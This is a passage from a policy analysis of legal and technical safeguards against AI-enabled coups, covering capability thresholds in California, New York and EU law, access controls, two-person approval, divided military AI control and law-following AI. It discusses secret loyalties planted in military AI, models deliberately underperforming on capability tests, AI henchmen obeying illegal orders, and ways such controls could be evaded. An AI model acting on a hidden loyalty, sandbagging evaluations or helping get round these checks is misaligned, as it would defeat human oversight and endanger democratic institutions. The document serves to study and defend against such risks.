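A leader who expects to face prosecution on leaving office is worse off doing nothing than the model has so far assumed. If L is the loss that such a leader expects from prosecution, measured on the same scale as W and S, the leader attempts a coup when

pW − (1 − p)qS > −L

With p at 0.5, W at 100, q at 0.8 and S at 200, the left side is −30. A leader who expects to lose nothing by leaving office peacefully refrains, but one who expects to lose 50 goes ahead, since −30 is better than −50.

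| Chance of success (p) | Value of the plot | Leader acts if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −82 | 82 |
| 0.4 | −56 | 56 |
| 0.5 | −30 | 30 |
| 0.6 | −4 | 4 |

The formula assumes that the old charges disappear if the coup fails. If a court could add them to the sentence for the coup, the leader would act at even odds only if L exceeded 60. But S, the punishment for the coup, is already at the sanction ceiling, so the old charges matter only to a failed leader who escapes conviction for the coup. If they count only then, the leader acts once L exceeds about 33. Harsher punishment for the coup can't solve the problem either, because with L at 50 and even odds, S would have to exceed 250.

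Julius Caesar is the classic example. As governor of Gaul he was immune from prosecution, and his enemies threatened to put him on trial once he gave up his command. Rather than give it up, he marched on Italy in January 49 BC. The Roman biographer Suetonius quotes Caesar as saying, over the bodies of his opponents at Pharsalus, that they would have condemned him if he hadn't turned to his army for help. Historians dispute how much the threat mattered, and Robert Morstein-Marx doubts that fear of a trial drove Caesar to war. In his own account, Caesar complains about the insult to his dignity and the loss of his right to stand for consul while absent. The story illustrates the formula but is weak evidence for it.

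Research on modern leaders gives some support to the idea that the threat of punishment can backfire. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that rulers responsible for atrocities became less likely to go into exile after 1998, the year of Pinochet's arrest in London. They seem to have concluded that exile no longer protected them, and stayed to fight. Political scientists writing in Talking Points Memo make a similar point about leaders who have killed dissidents or committed war crimes. But they argue that punishing failed plotters doesn't have this drawback, because nobody needs to persuade a failed plotter to give up power. The research on exile, however, concerns leaders who refuse to leave, which is different from attempting a self-coup.

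Bolsonaro's case suggests that prosecution can both encourage a plot and weaken it. He was already under criminal investigation when he lost the election, so leaving office was risky for him. Da Ros and Gehrke say that he became more belligerent as the courts blocked his gradual attempts to gain power. But they think he would probably have stayed in power without the courts' rulings. In the model, if L is 50 and the courts' resistance cuts the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, the plot is worth −82 and the leader gives up after all.

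Governments can reduce L by promising immunity to leaders who leave peacefully. Immunity leaves past crimes unpunished and gives the next leader reason to expect forgiveness for crimes in office. The promise also works only if the leader trusts it. Courts in Argentina, Chile and Turkey eventually tried people whom amnesties had once protected, and a ruler who knows that history may prefer to keep control of the army.

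The same problem could affect precondition rules. In the model, detecting a forbidden step ends the plot. But inspectors might discover a secret loyalty, and prosecutors might announce charges while the executive who planted it still controls the AI systems. Doing nothing would then bring a penalty of 100, so a plot with even odds looks better than a trial. The authorities would need to cut off the executive's access to the systems before announcing the charges.

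### How failed coups strengthen dictators

Punishing plotters can also strengthen a ruler who already faces few limits. In dictatorships, rulers who survive a coup attempt tend to gain more personal control over the army, the party and appointments, according to data on 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. A failed coup lets the ruler see who is disloyal. It also weakens the main check on a dictator, the threat that his allies will remove him, because they have just seen somebody try and fail.

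In Libya, for example, Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 at the head of a twelve-member council of officers, and by 1974 he had given up his administrative posts. In 1975 a faction of the council attempted a coup. Gaddafi purged the council down to five members, abolished it in 1977, and filled sensitive security posts with men from his own tribe and later his family. He ruled until 2011.

Powell, Chacha and Smith, in *Opening Up, or Digging In?*, examine the claim that even a failed coup roughly doubles the chance that an authoritarian regime becomes democratic. The theory is that a frightened ruler shares power to survive. Case studies in Africa suggest that the statistics exaggerate this effect, and that a failed coup tends to push a country further in the direction it was already going. After a coup attempt failed in Bolivia, Chin and Wright thought it might strengthen public and military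 opposition to coups, or might lead to more personal rule. They thought much depended on how the government investigated and punished the coup's leaders.

Who punishes the plotters therefore matters as much as how severely they are punished. De Bruin and Sullivan describe research on failed plots in seven African countries between 1957 and 1994, which found that rulers tended to put plotters from their own coalition on trial but punish political opponents outside the law. A president who survived a coup attempt would also have a plausible reason to demand military AI that obeys only the president.

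## Capability thresholds and access controls

The law can punish preparations for a seizure of power only if those preparations are illegal. Planting a hidden loyalty in a military AI system may be legal today. If so, a prosecutor who discovers one has nothing to charge. Two kinds of precondition rule could fill this gap. A capability threshold is a measured level of AI ability, or a proxy such as training compute, at which legal duties begin. An access control is a rule or technical barrier that limits who may use a system, for what, and with whose approval. Once a system reaches the threshold, its developer must start taking precautions, including access controls.

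California, New York and the European Union already have thresholds for the most advanced AI models. Their lawmakers were thinking more about weapons, hacking and runaway AI than about coups, but the laws show how such rules work and which dangers they miss.

### What triggers the duties

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the simplest trigger for regulation. California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies qualify as large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

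New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two thresholds. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first version defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single model and more than $100 million on compute in total, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

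A developer can calculate its training compute before it starts, and the figure is hard to dispute afterwards. But compute does not measure what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year.

The revenue test could also miss a developer that keeps its best model to itself, since the developer would earn nothing from selling that model. If investors covered its costs and no affiliate had large sales, it could stay below $500 million in revenue while holding the most capable system in the world.

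Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A provider can contest this presumption with evidence of what its model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

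The EU's standard depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. The best model always qualifies, however harmless, while a model that could help with a coup might not qualify if its rivals were far ahead and its training stayed below the compute threshold. That is partly sensible, since an ability that everybody has gives a plotter less of an advantage. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that helps providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) show that they comply with the Act, also lists the number of business customers and end users among the sources of systemic risk. A model that only three executives could use would score low on that measure.

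Lawmakers can also define the trigger by predicted harm, as both state laws do for a "catastrophic risk". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California law confirms that the two laws share one definition. They use compute and revenue to decide which developers have duties, and predicted harm to decide which dangers those developers must look for. Measured ability matters only through the tests and thresholds that developers choose for themselves.

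### What developers must do, and what a breach costs

A large developer in California must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from tampering. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes almost the same duties, but a large developer must also file a statement of who owns it before it may operate a model in the state.

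| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Any provider of such a model |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
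| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company that fails to publish its framework, or breaks it, is liable even if its models never hurt anybody. The fines are therefore act-based sanctions, and each state's attorney general can seek them while the courts still work. The reports on internal use are especially relevant to exclusive access, because a plotter inside a company would probably use a model the public had never seen.

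The state fines are small, though. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $500 million. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. The company pays the fine, so an executive who planted a secret loyalty would personally lose almost nothing. In the earlier model, if the early penalty T is close to zero, the plotter goes ahead unless detection is certain. Laws like these can expose a plot or make it harder to carry out, but they are unlikely to deter anyone from starting one.

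Developers also write the rules they must follow. A company could add a threshold for coup-related abilities to its framework, and the state could fine it for ignoring that threshold. But the company could later remove the threshold, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Whether a bloodless seizure counts

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

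Suppose Dr Reeves, the head of the AI project in Forethought's scenario, runs a private company and has secretly made the army's robots loyal to him. The robots surround the White House, and the government surrenders without a shot. One of the listed conditions probably applies, because the robots have escaped the control of their user, the army. But nobody has died. A lawyer could argue that the army has lost more than $1 billion worth of robots, though lawmakers probably didn't mean that by loss of property. The damage to the constitution has no dollar value, and both laws exclude falls in share prices.

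Other routes meet none of the listed conditions. If Reeves personally directed AI systems to hack the army's computers, he would be providing human oversight himself. A president who used AI to check every government memo for loyalty would need no weapon and no escaped model. A self-coup may also take years, which makes it hard to call a single incident.

The definition concerns a risk rather than an outcome, so it is somewhat broader than this makes it sound. A developer assessing secret loyalties in combat robots could reasonably foresee that a takeover might kill more than 50 people, even if a particular takeover turned out to be bloodless, and the duties would then apply. But the developer decides what to assess, and one that had planted the loyalty would be unlikely to include it.

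California's incident reporting has a related gap. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are reportable only if they cause death or injury. A planted loyalty would therefore go unreported until somebody was hurt. According to the legislative analysis, late amendments narrowed some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". That turned what could have been a rule about acts into a rule about harm, which is the wrong direction when the harm would disable the courts.

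The New York and California laws apply even less to government projects. New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, so Reeves, who runs a federal project in the original scenario, would have no duties. California's act excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A president who wanted military AI that obeyed only him could presumably write that requirement into the contract.

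The EU definition comes closer to covering a seizure of power, because a systemic risk can consist of negative effects on public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 110*, includes effects on democratic processes. The Code of Practice goes further and includes "concentration of power" among the examples that providers must draw on when they list possible risks.

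But the Code's shorter list of risks, which every signatory must always assess, doesn't include a seizure of power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For anything else, the provider decides whether the risk qualifies. One of the essential criteria is that the impact can spread "at scale across the value chain". If nobody else may use the model, the provider could argue that a takeover by its own chief executive fails this criterion, because no other businesses build on it. The AI Act also leaves out AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

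Lawmakers could close much of the gap in state law by expanding the definition of catastrophic risk to include, for example, a foreseeable risk that a model will help a person or small group unlawfully take control of a government, whether or not anyone is hurt. The word "unlawfully" would be hard to apply to a self-coup, in which each step may look legal. California's annual review won't prompt this change. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

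### What a coup threshold would have to measure

A new definition would oblige developers to look for the danger, but they would still need a way to recognise it. Forethought names the relevant abilities: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. Companies that follow the EU Code already have to assess risks from persuasion and cyber offence. The Code also lists long-term planning and the control of physical systems as possible sources of risk, but nothing on its list corresponds to public administration.

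Adding up scores in six areas would miss the main way AI weakens deterrence, which is by replacing accomplices. A more direct test would measure how many people a plot still needs. Testers could give teams of different sizes the same AI system and a simulated government, and record the smallest team that completes the steps of a takeover. In the earlier model, the leader gave up once 28 people had to know about the plot. If the smallest successful team fell from 200 people to 20 in a year, regulators would have reason to act, whatever the AI's scores on cyber benchmarks.

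Nobody knows how to make a takeover simulation realistic. A takeover's success depends on what soldiers believe other soldiers will do, and testers can't reproduce those beliefs with much confidence. They would also struggle to score strategic plans, since there is no quick way to check whether one is good.

The danger also depends on facts outside the model. The same system is much less dangerous if five rival companies have it than if only one does, and less dangerous in an office than in command of an army. A coup threshold would therefore have to compare a company's best internal model with what everyone else has, and count how many weapons and officials depend on that model. No company could supply that information about its rivals, but an outside body with a right to inspect several companies might.

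A model with a secret loyalty could deliberately do badly on capability tests. The Code requires evaluators to use methods that reduce the risk of such deception, but it can't guarantee that they work. Even with an honest model, the timing of reports is a problem. Under the Code, a provider updates its report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would nearly triple in six.

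Any fixed threshold will also be either too low or too high. The abilities that help a plotter are also useful to hospitals, banks and honest civil servants, so a low threshold would burden almost every advanced model, and a high one might take effect too late. Regulators could reduce the harm from a badly set threshold by starting with light duties, such as reporting who can use the model, and adding stricter ones as the evidence grows.

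### How access controls work

Logging is the least intrusive control. The system records who gave it each instruction, what it did in response, and whether its safeguards were on. A plotter who designs a takeover with an AI adviser leaves a trail, which raises the chance of detection, c. The log helps only if the plotter can't edit it, so someone outside the plotter's control has to hold a copy. Logging also creates a danger, because whoever reads everyone's instructions learns a great deal about possible opponents. That is a reason to start by logging the few people who can use the most capable models without safeguards, and not to log ordinary customers.

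Investigators may also find a hidden loyalty in old records once better tests exist. Signatories to the Code must keep descriptions of a model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after it goes on the market. That measure doesn't require them to keep the model itself or its training data, which a later investigator would need.

Customer checks work like a bank's checks on new clients. The Code gives the example of a developer that first offers a model only to vetted users, then gradually extends access as it learns how people use it. These checks could stop a small armed group from buying expert help with hacking. They would do little to stop the most likely plotters, because a defence ministry would pass any identity check and an AI company's chief executive isn't a customer.

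When developers sell AI to governments, the terms of sale matter more than the buyer's identity. Forethought wants contracts for government AI to forbid help with coups, and wants developers to enforce some of those terms technically so that a leader can't remove them alone. For example, a developer could train a system to refuse to help with coups, so a president would need the company's help to change that behavior.

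Requiring approval from more than one person is the control that most directly changes the plotter's calculation. Suppose the plotter needs a colleague's signature to plant a secret loyalty, and the colleague has a 30 percent chance of refusing and reporting the plan. With T at 100, the plot with a 0.9 chance of success is worth about 22 to its leader, who goes ahead. If two colleagues must sign, and each decides independently, the chance of a report rises to 51 percent and the plot is worth about −15.

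This depends on who chooses the colleagues. If the leader picks two loyal friends, each with a 5 percent chance of reporting, the plot is worth about 57. Refusals also need to leave a record, or the leader can quietly ask one person after another until somebody signs.

### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The United States has long used this approach for nuclear weapons. Its two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

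Launching a Minuteman missile takes even more people. Two officers in an underground control centre check the codes in the launch order, then turn their keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another control centre must do the same. A rogue officer therefore needs accomplices in both centres, and the military, not the officer, decides who is on duty.

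AI developers could copy several of these features. The lock on the missile is physical, so it doesn't rely on anyone's willingness to follow the rule. Software could similarly block a training run, or the release of a version without safeguards, until it received two valid approvals. The approvers should come from different departments, so that one manager can't put pressure on both. They would also need time and skill to understand what they were approving, since a hidden loyalty in thousands of lines of training code is much harder to spot than a colleague reaching for a key.

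Two-person control of missile launches is an imperfect model for AI companies. Launches are rare, but people inside an AI company use its models constantly. Requiring two signatures for every instruction would be unworkable, so companies would have to reserve them for dangerous steps, such as changing a model's loyalties, removing its safeguards, copying its weights or devoting a large share of the company's computers to one person's project. Someone who copies the weights and has enough computers can also run the model without anyone's approval, while a stolen missile key is useless outside the control centre. If companies let AI systems act as approvers, two systems derived from the same compromised model would provide only one check.

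The biggest limit of two-person control is that it binds the officers who carry out a launch order but not the person who gives it. A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the officers check only that the order is authentic. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Applying the same rule to an army's AI would protect it from a rogue colonel but not from a head of state attempting a self-coup.

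### Controls that bind the people in charge

Most computer security protects an organisation's leaders from everyone else, and a chief executive, the company equivalent of a president, can usually tell the security team to grant an exception. Forethought therefore recommends security that holds even against senior executives, to prevent both secret loyalties and unapproved use of models without safeguards.

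The Code's definition of insider threats already includes senior management, and signatories must state which threats, including those from insiders, their security is meant to withstand. They must keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, with alerts if the weights are copied to an unregistered device. They must also limit access to named people and programs and review the list at least every six months. Signatories may use other measures if those achieve the same objectives.

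The requirement in California and New York is looser. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't specify who can authorise a change. If the chief executive can, a loyalty planted in the model on their orders is authorised, and the company has broken no rule about tampering.

Access controls can bind executives only if nobody can authorise an exception alone. The people who grant access shouldn't be able to use it themselves, and an executive who asks for an exception shouldn't be able to dismiss whoever refuses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes something similar for models that companies use internally. Each company would write rules on who may use such a system and under what conditions, with levels of access based on need and possibly on security clearance. One team would monitor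 how staff use the systems, and a separate board would oversee decisions to deploy them. But the proposal is addressed to companies, so it would bind a chief executive only as long as the company kept it.

California protects some people likely to notice a violation. A company may not retaliate against covered employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before passing it. An ordinary engineer who found strange instructions in the training data would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and it might be hard to say which law the instructions broke.

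### Security against concentration

All of these controls reduce the number of people who can use a powerful system. This can help someone plotting to take over a country, who benefits from being the only one with access. A restriction that keeps a hacker from using AI to attack a power station may therefore make a takeover easier. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the other side of this tension when they warn that decentralising AI may make rules harder to enforce.

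Two companies limited access to their models' hacking abilities in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in software. In September, OpenAI began a broad release of GPT-6 Astra, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities.

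Both decisions are easy to defend as protection against criminals, because they gave defenders time to repair their systems before attackers had the same tools. But each company chose who would have access, and its own staff kept abilities that almost nobody else had. Astra's restriction concentrates capability less, since the public loses only the skill most obviously useful for breaking into military systems. Neither release is evidence that anyone was planning to seize power, but a company with such a plan could restrict its model in the same way and give the same reasons.

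California law is stricter about limited releases than about purely internal use. Giving a model to a few customers for their own use counts as deployment, so the developer has to publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. If only the company's staff use the model, the state gets confidential summaries, which the public cannot see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that companies will increasingly keep their best systems to themselves for competitive reasons, which would make confidential reporting more common.

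Forethought proposes sharing capabilities with several independent parties, but far fewer than everyone. A calculation with invented numbers shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose each party with access has a 1 percent chance of leaking or misusing the system in a way that helps criminals, and that if one party attempts a takeover, each of the others has a 50 percent chance of noticing and stopping it.

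| Parties with access | Chance of a leak or criminal misuse | Chance that nobody stops a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | Close to 0 |

The first few additional parties provide most of the protection against a takeover, while the risk of misuse keeps growing as more are added. With these numbers, somewhere between five and ten parties looks reasonable. This assumes that the parties are independent, want to stop a takeover and aren't tempted to join it. Five companies that rent computers from the same supplier, or that all answer to the same president, might count as one in a crisis.

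How a company shares its model matters as much as with whom. If the other parties use the model over the internet, the developer can keep its logs and safeguards, but it can also cut them off when a coup begins. If they hold their own copies of the weights, they are harder to cut off, but the weights could be stolen from more places. A compromise would be to give full copies to two or three well-protected institutions, such as a legislature's technical office or another country's security agency, and online access to the rest. Those institutions would also need the newest version at the same time as the developer's leadership, because a six-month-old model may be little help against the current one.

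Restrictions also stop being useful once others catch up. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. At that point, restricting access no longer keeps the capability from criminals, and the developer no longer has an advantage over everybody else. Until then, a restriction should have an end date or a condition for lifting it, because an emergency measure against hackers could otherwise leave the same few people with exclusive access for years.

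## Dividing control and giving outsiders the right to inspect

Access controls limit who may use a powerful system, but somebody still has to run them. Two other kinds of precondition rule apply to the people who do. Distribution of control means that no single person or body can direct enough AI capability to take over. An audit right gives an outside body the legal power to inspect models, records and use without the developer's consent. Lawmakers have tried to divide control over armies for more than three centuries, so there is a record of how such rules work and how people get around them.

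### Old limits on armies

James II of England enlarged his army after putting down a rebellion in 1685 and kept it in peacetime. After his overthrow, the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to raise or keep a standing army in the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The rule binds the Crown whether or not the king means to use the army against his subjects, and it carries no penalty.

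The Mutiny Act of 1689 let officers court-martial soldiers for mutiny and desertion, but it expired after a few months, and later versions usually lasted a year. Parliament could withdraw its consent to the army by not renewing the act. A king who stopped summoning Parliament would soon have had an army he could not lawfully discipline.

The rule covered only peacetime and only the kingdom itself. For much of the eighteenth century, Britain kept about 12,000 soldiers in Ireland at Irish expense. The rule also can't protect a parliament from an army it has approved. In 1653, Oliver Cromwell had thrown out the members of Parliament with soldiers whom Parliament itself had raised.

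The US Constitution lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time. House members serve two-year terms, so each new House has to decide whether to keep funding it. Alexander Hamilton defended the rule in *Federalist* No. 26 by arguing that plots against liberty take time. He reasoned that an army big enough to threaten the country would have to grow in stages, and that the president and Congress would have to keep up a conspiracy through several elections. His argument depends on a dangerous army taking years to build, in full public view. A software update could make an existing army of robots loyal to one person overnight, without any new funding.

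The limit also has a gap that matters for AI. In 1904 the US Solicitor General concluded that it covers only raising and supporting armies in a narrow sense, not the equipment they use. The Attorney General relied on that opinion in 1948 to approve open-ended funding for Air Force aircraft. On this reading the limit applies to soldiers' pay but probably not to combat robots, so replacing soldiers with robots would move most of an army's strength outside the rule. Presidents can also redirect money. During the October 2025 government shutdown, when Congress had not passed a budget, the Trump administration paid troops from funds meant for research.

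### Several suppliers and a cap on command

Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from multiple providers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Using multiple providers is meant to limit the damage if a company plants a secret loyalty, because only that company's systems would have it. Limiting each person's control is meant to guard against a general or head of state whom the systems obey openly. Multiple providers would not protect against a president if all of their systems took the president's orders.

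If enacted, the supplier rule would apply whenever the armed forces bought AI for weapons or command, and it would bind the officials who sign the contracts. The simplest way to enforce it would be to bar the treasury from paying for purchases that break it. The cap would apply to whoever gives the orders. Lawmakers could require the systems to reject any command that would put one person over the cap until a second authority confirms it.

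Neither rule works well if a small share of the force is enough to seize power. Davidson thought a tenth of a military's AI systems might be enough if the rest did nothing. Five equal suppliers would each build 20 percent, and bringing every supplier below a tenth would take at least eleven. No army is likely to manage that many. The other suppliers' systems would therefore need standing instructions to act, such as defending the legislature against other robots. A mistake in those instructions could itself start fighting.

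Rulers have long set one armed force against another, for example by keeping a presidential guard outside the army's chain of command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that such counterweights make coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new one can provoke an attempt because officers resent the rival. AI suppliers have no military units to protect, but generals might react the same way if lawmakers split up their robot units.

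Both rules are easy to satisfy without dividing control. Five suppliers might build on the same underlying model, or all rely on one contractor for the software that links their systems. A president could stay within a personal cap by spreading command among ten loyal appointees. To prevent this, the cap would also have to count everything a person's appointees direct, but it would then restrict the president's ordinary authority over the armed forces. In the United States, that would raise a constitutional question about the commander-in-chief's powers. Congress would be on safer constitutional ground refusing to buy systems without a cap than telling a president which orders to give.

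### Approval by the legislature

O'Keefe's proposal for the Institute for Law & AI comes closest to the old rule on army funding. Congress would list certain government functions as "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI from them by default. His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. To use AI for any of these, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal covering the system, its safeguards, the test results and the people allowed to operate it. Congress could amend the proposal before voting on it as ordinary legislation.

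The ban would apply to federal employees and the companies that sell to them. Anyone who wilfully broke it, or wilfully helped someone else break it, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has provided. The penalties would therefore fall on subordinates and suppliers, who are easier to deter than the president.

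He prefers a vote on each system to a general code because a statute can't define good character in an AI system, but a committee can examine how a particular system behaved in tests, much as senators examine a nominee's record. He argues that if a few systems come to do the work of whole departments, their design will matter at least as much as who runs those departments.

How well the rule worked would depend on three details. First, Congress would approve testing and development in advance, and O'Keefe accepts that a careless definition of testing would let the executive deploy a system and call it a trial. Second, the only military deployments on the list are domestic, so an army of robots bought for a foreign war could grow without a vote, as the regiments in Ireland did. Third, it matters how an approval ends. If it lasts until Congress repeals it, the president can veto the repeal,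 and Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to override the veto. If it expires after two years, the president needs a majority in Congress to renew it. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky cases, but the history of army funding is a reason to use them for every approval.

O'Keefe concedes that it is reasonable to worry that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. He would give Congress its own technical office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, so that members don't have to rely on the executive's account of its own systems. Gridlock is less of a problem for a rule whose default is "no", and he would exempt most agencies so that hospitals and tax offices don't have to wait for approval. A bigger weakness is that the rule assumes Congress is willing to refuse. A president whose party controls both houses could win approval for almost anything.

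### Systems that refuse illegal orders

The rules so far limit who can give orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) also proposes limiting which orders AI systems carry out. AI agents, meaning systems that pursue tasks on their own, would refuse to break the law even when their user told them to. The paper calls an agent without this constraint an AI henchman. It follows the law only when a violation would get its boss into trouble.

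In a scenario from O'Keefe et al. set in 2032, President Palmer is losing her campaign for re-election and secretly orders a team of military AI hacking agents to kill her opponent. The agents take over his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers. Human soldiers would have had a duty to disobey. Palmer might also expect to go unpunished, since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that presidents are immune from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. Lawyers disagree about whether that immunity would cover an assassination, but O'Keefe et al. write that a president who merely found it plausible might be confident enough to give the order.

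In another scenario, liability disappears without any change in the law. A prison warden punishes an inmate by withholding medicine, which permanently damages the inmate's eyesight. The inmate could sue a human warden for damages. But an AI system running the prison isn't a "person" who can be sued under the statute, the medical staff were deceived, and the state itself may be immune. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, participants at the Cambridge workshop disagreed about how well liability would control private companies' AI, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

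O'Keefe et al. say that the law could place duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. They most favor a rule for government roles in which lawbreaking would threaten life, liberty or the rule of law. An agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law before an agency could deploy it in such a role. Courts could treat orders from an agent that failed the requirement as void. Congress could also require the government to run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified ones. The chip rule is the most interesting of these for a seizure of power, because the chips would keep rejecting uncertified agents even after judges had been removed.

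A legal gap has to be filled first, because existing law imposes duties on persons and AI agents aren't persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) says that telling AI to follow the law is at present somewhat like telling cows to follow it. One solution is to forbid specific acts regardless of the agent's state of mind. This would work well against coups, because a rule could bar combat robots from approaching the parliament building without requiring the proof of intent that a treason charge does.

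It is less clear that developers can build such agents reliably. O'Keefe et al. say that nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced system will obey any given set of constraints. AI systems' legal knowledge has improved quickly, from GPT-3.5 getting no better than a B in law school exams in 2022 to OpenAI's o3 earning several A+ grades by 2025, according to the proceedings. But the facts in an exam question are accurate, whereas a plotter would lie to the robots, telling them that terrorists had entered the parliament and that the troops were there to protect it. Too much caution is also dangerous, since a weapon that wrongly fails to fire on a lawful target puts the soldiers relying on it at risk.

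### If the usurper rewrites the law

Even if all of this works and the army's AI systems obey the law perfectly, a usurper who changes the law gains an obedient army. In 1958, Pakistan's Supreme Court declared a coup lawful twenty days after it happened. Robots built to follow the courts' interpretation of the law would have served the new regime from that day, without the private doubts a human soldier might have had.

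O'Keefe et al. come nearest to an answer when they explain why AI should follow the law rather than its developer's values. They argue that law has more legitimacy than any other source of values because a bill has to pass several bodies with different electorates and then survive review by independent judges. A junta's decree passes none of these tests. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, include legitimacy in their definition, which refers to rules developed "through legitimate institutions and processes". They also call legal compliance a lower bound and say developers should add other safeguards. But somebody has to tell the AI which institutions are legitimate, and judges in Pakistan and Uganda answered that question in the usurper's favour.

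One idea among the original article's open questions is that an AI agent might decide what is legal by predicting how a court would rule. O'Keefe et al. say that the prediction must leave out the chance of bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. The same principle could require an agent to ignore the rulings of a court that had just been purged, but an agent that chooses which courts count has itself acquired a lot of power.

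They also worry that a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following system at once, so they propose a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. If a leader's allies held 30 percent of judgeships, a random panel of three would have a friendly majority about 22 percent of the time, whereas a leader who could pick the judge would always get an ally. Random panels protect less well once a leader has captured most judges. If allies held 60 percent of judgeships, the panel would be friendly about 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single judge drawn at random.

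The hardest case is a president who announces a new reading of the law, because US presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe et al. leave open whether Congress could lawfully require the government to use AI that would sometimes refuse to follow such an interpretation, though the success of a self-coup could depend on the answer.

The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* suggests that military AI should stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This avoids having to decide who is right, but neutrality would favour whoever moved first.

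Law-following robots would make a military coup less likely to succeed, because the plotters need the army before they can rewrite the law, and the robots would refuse them while the old law still applied. The constraint doesn't have to outlast the coup to have this effect. In a self-coup, however, the leader changes the law first and the robots follow it. A built-in delay might help. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by voting twice, with a general election in between. Military AI could similarly ignore any change to the rules on elections, term limits or command until a newly elected legislature had confirmed it. That would also delay honest reforms, and it fails if the leader can rig the election.

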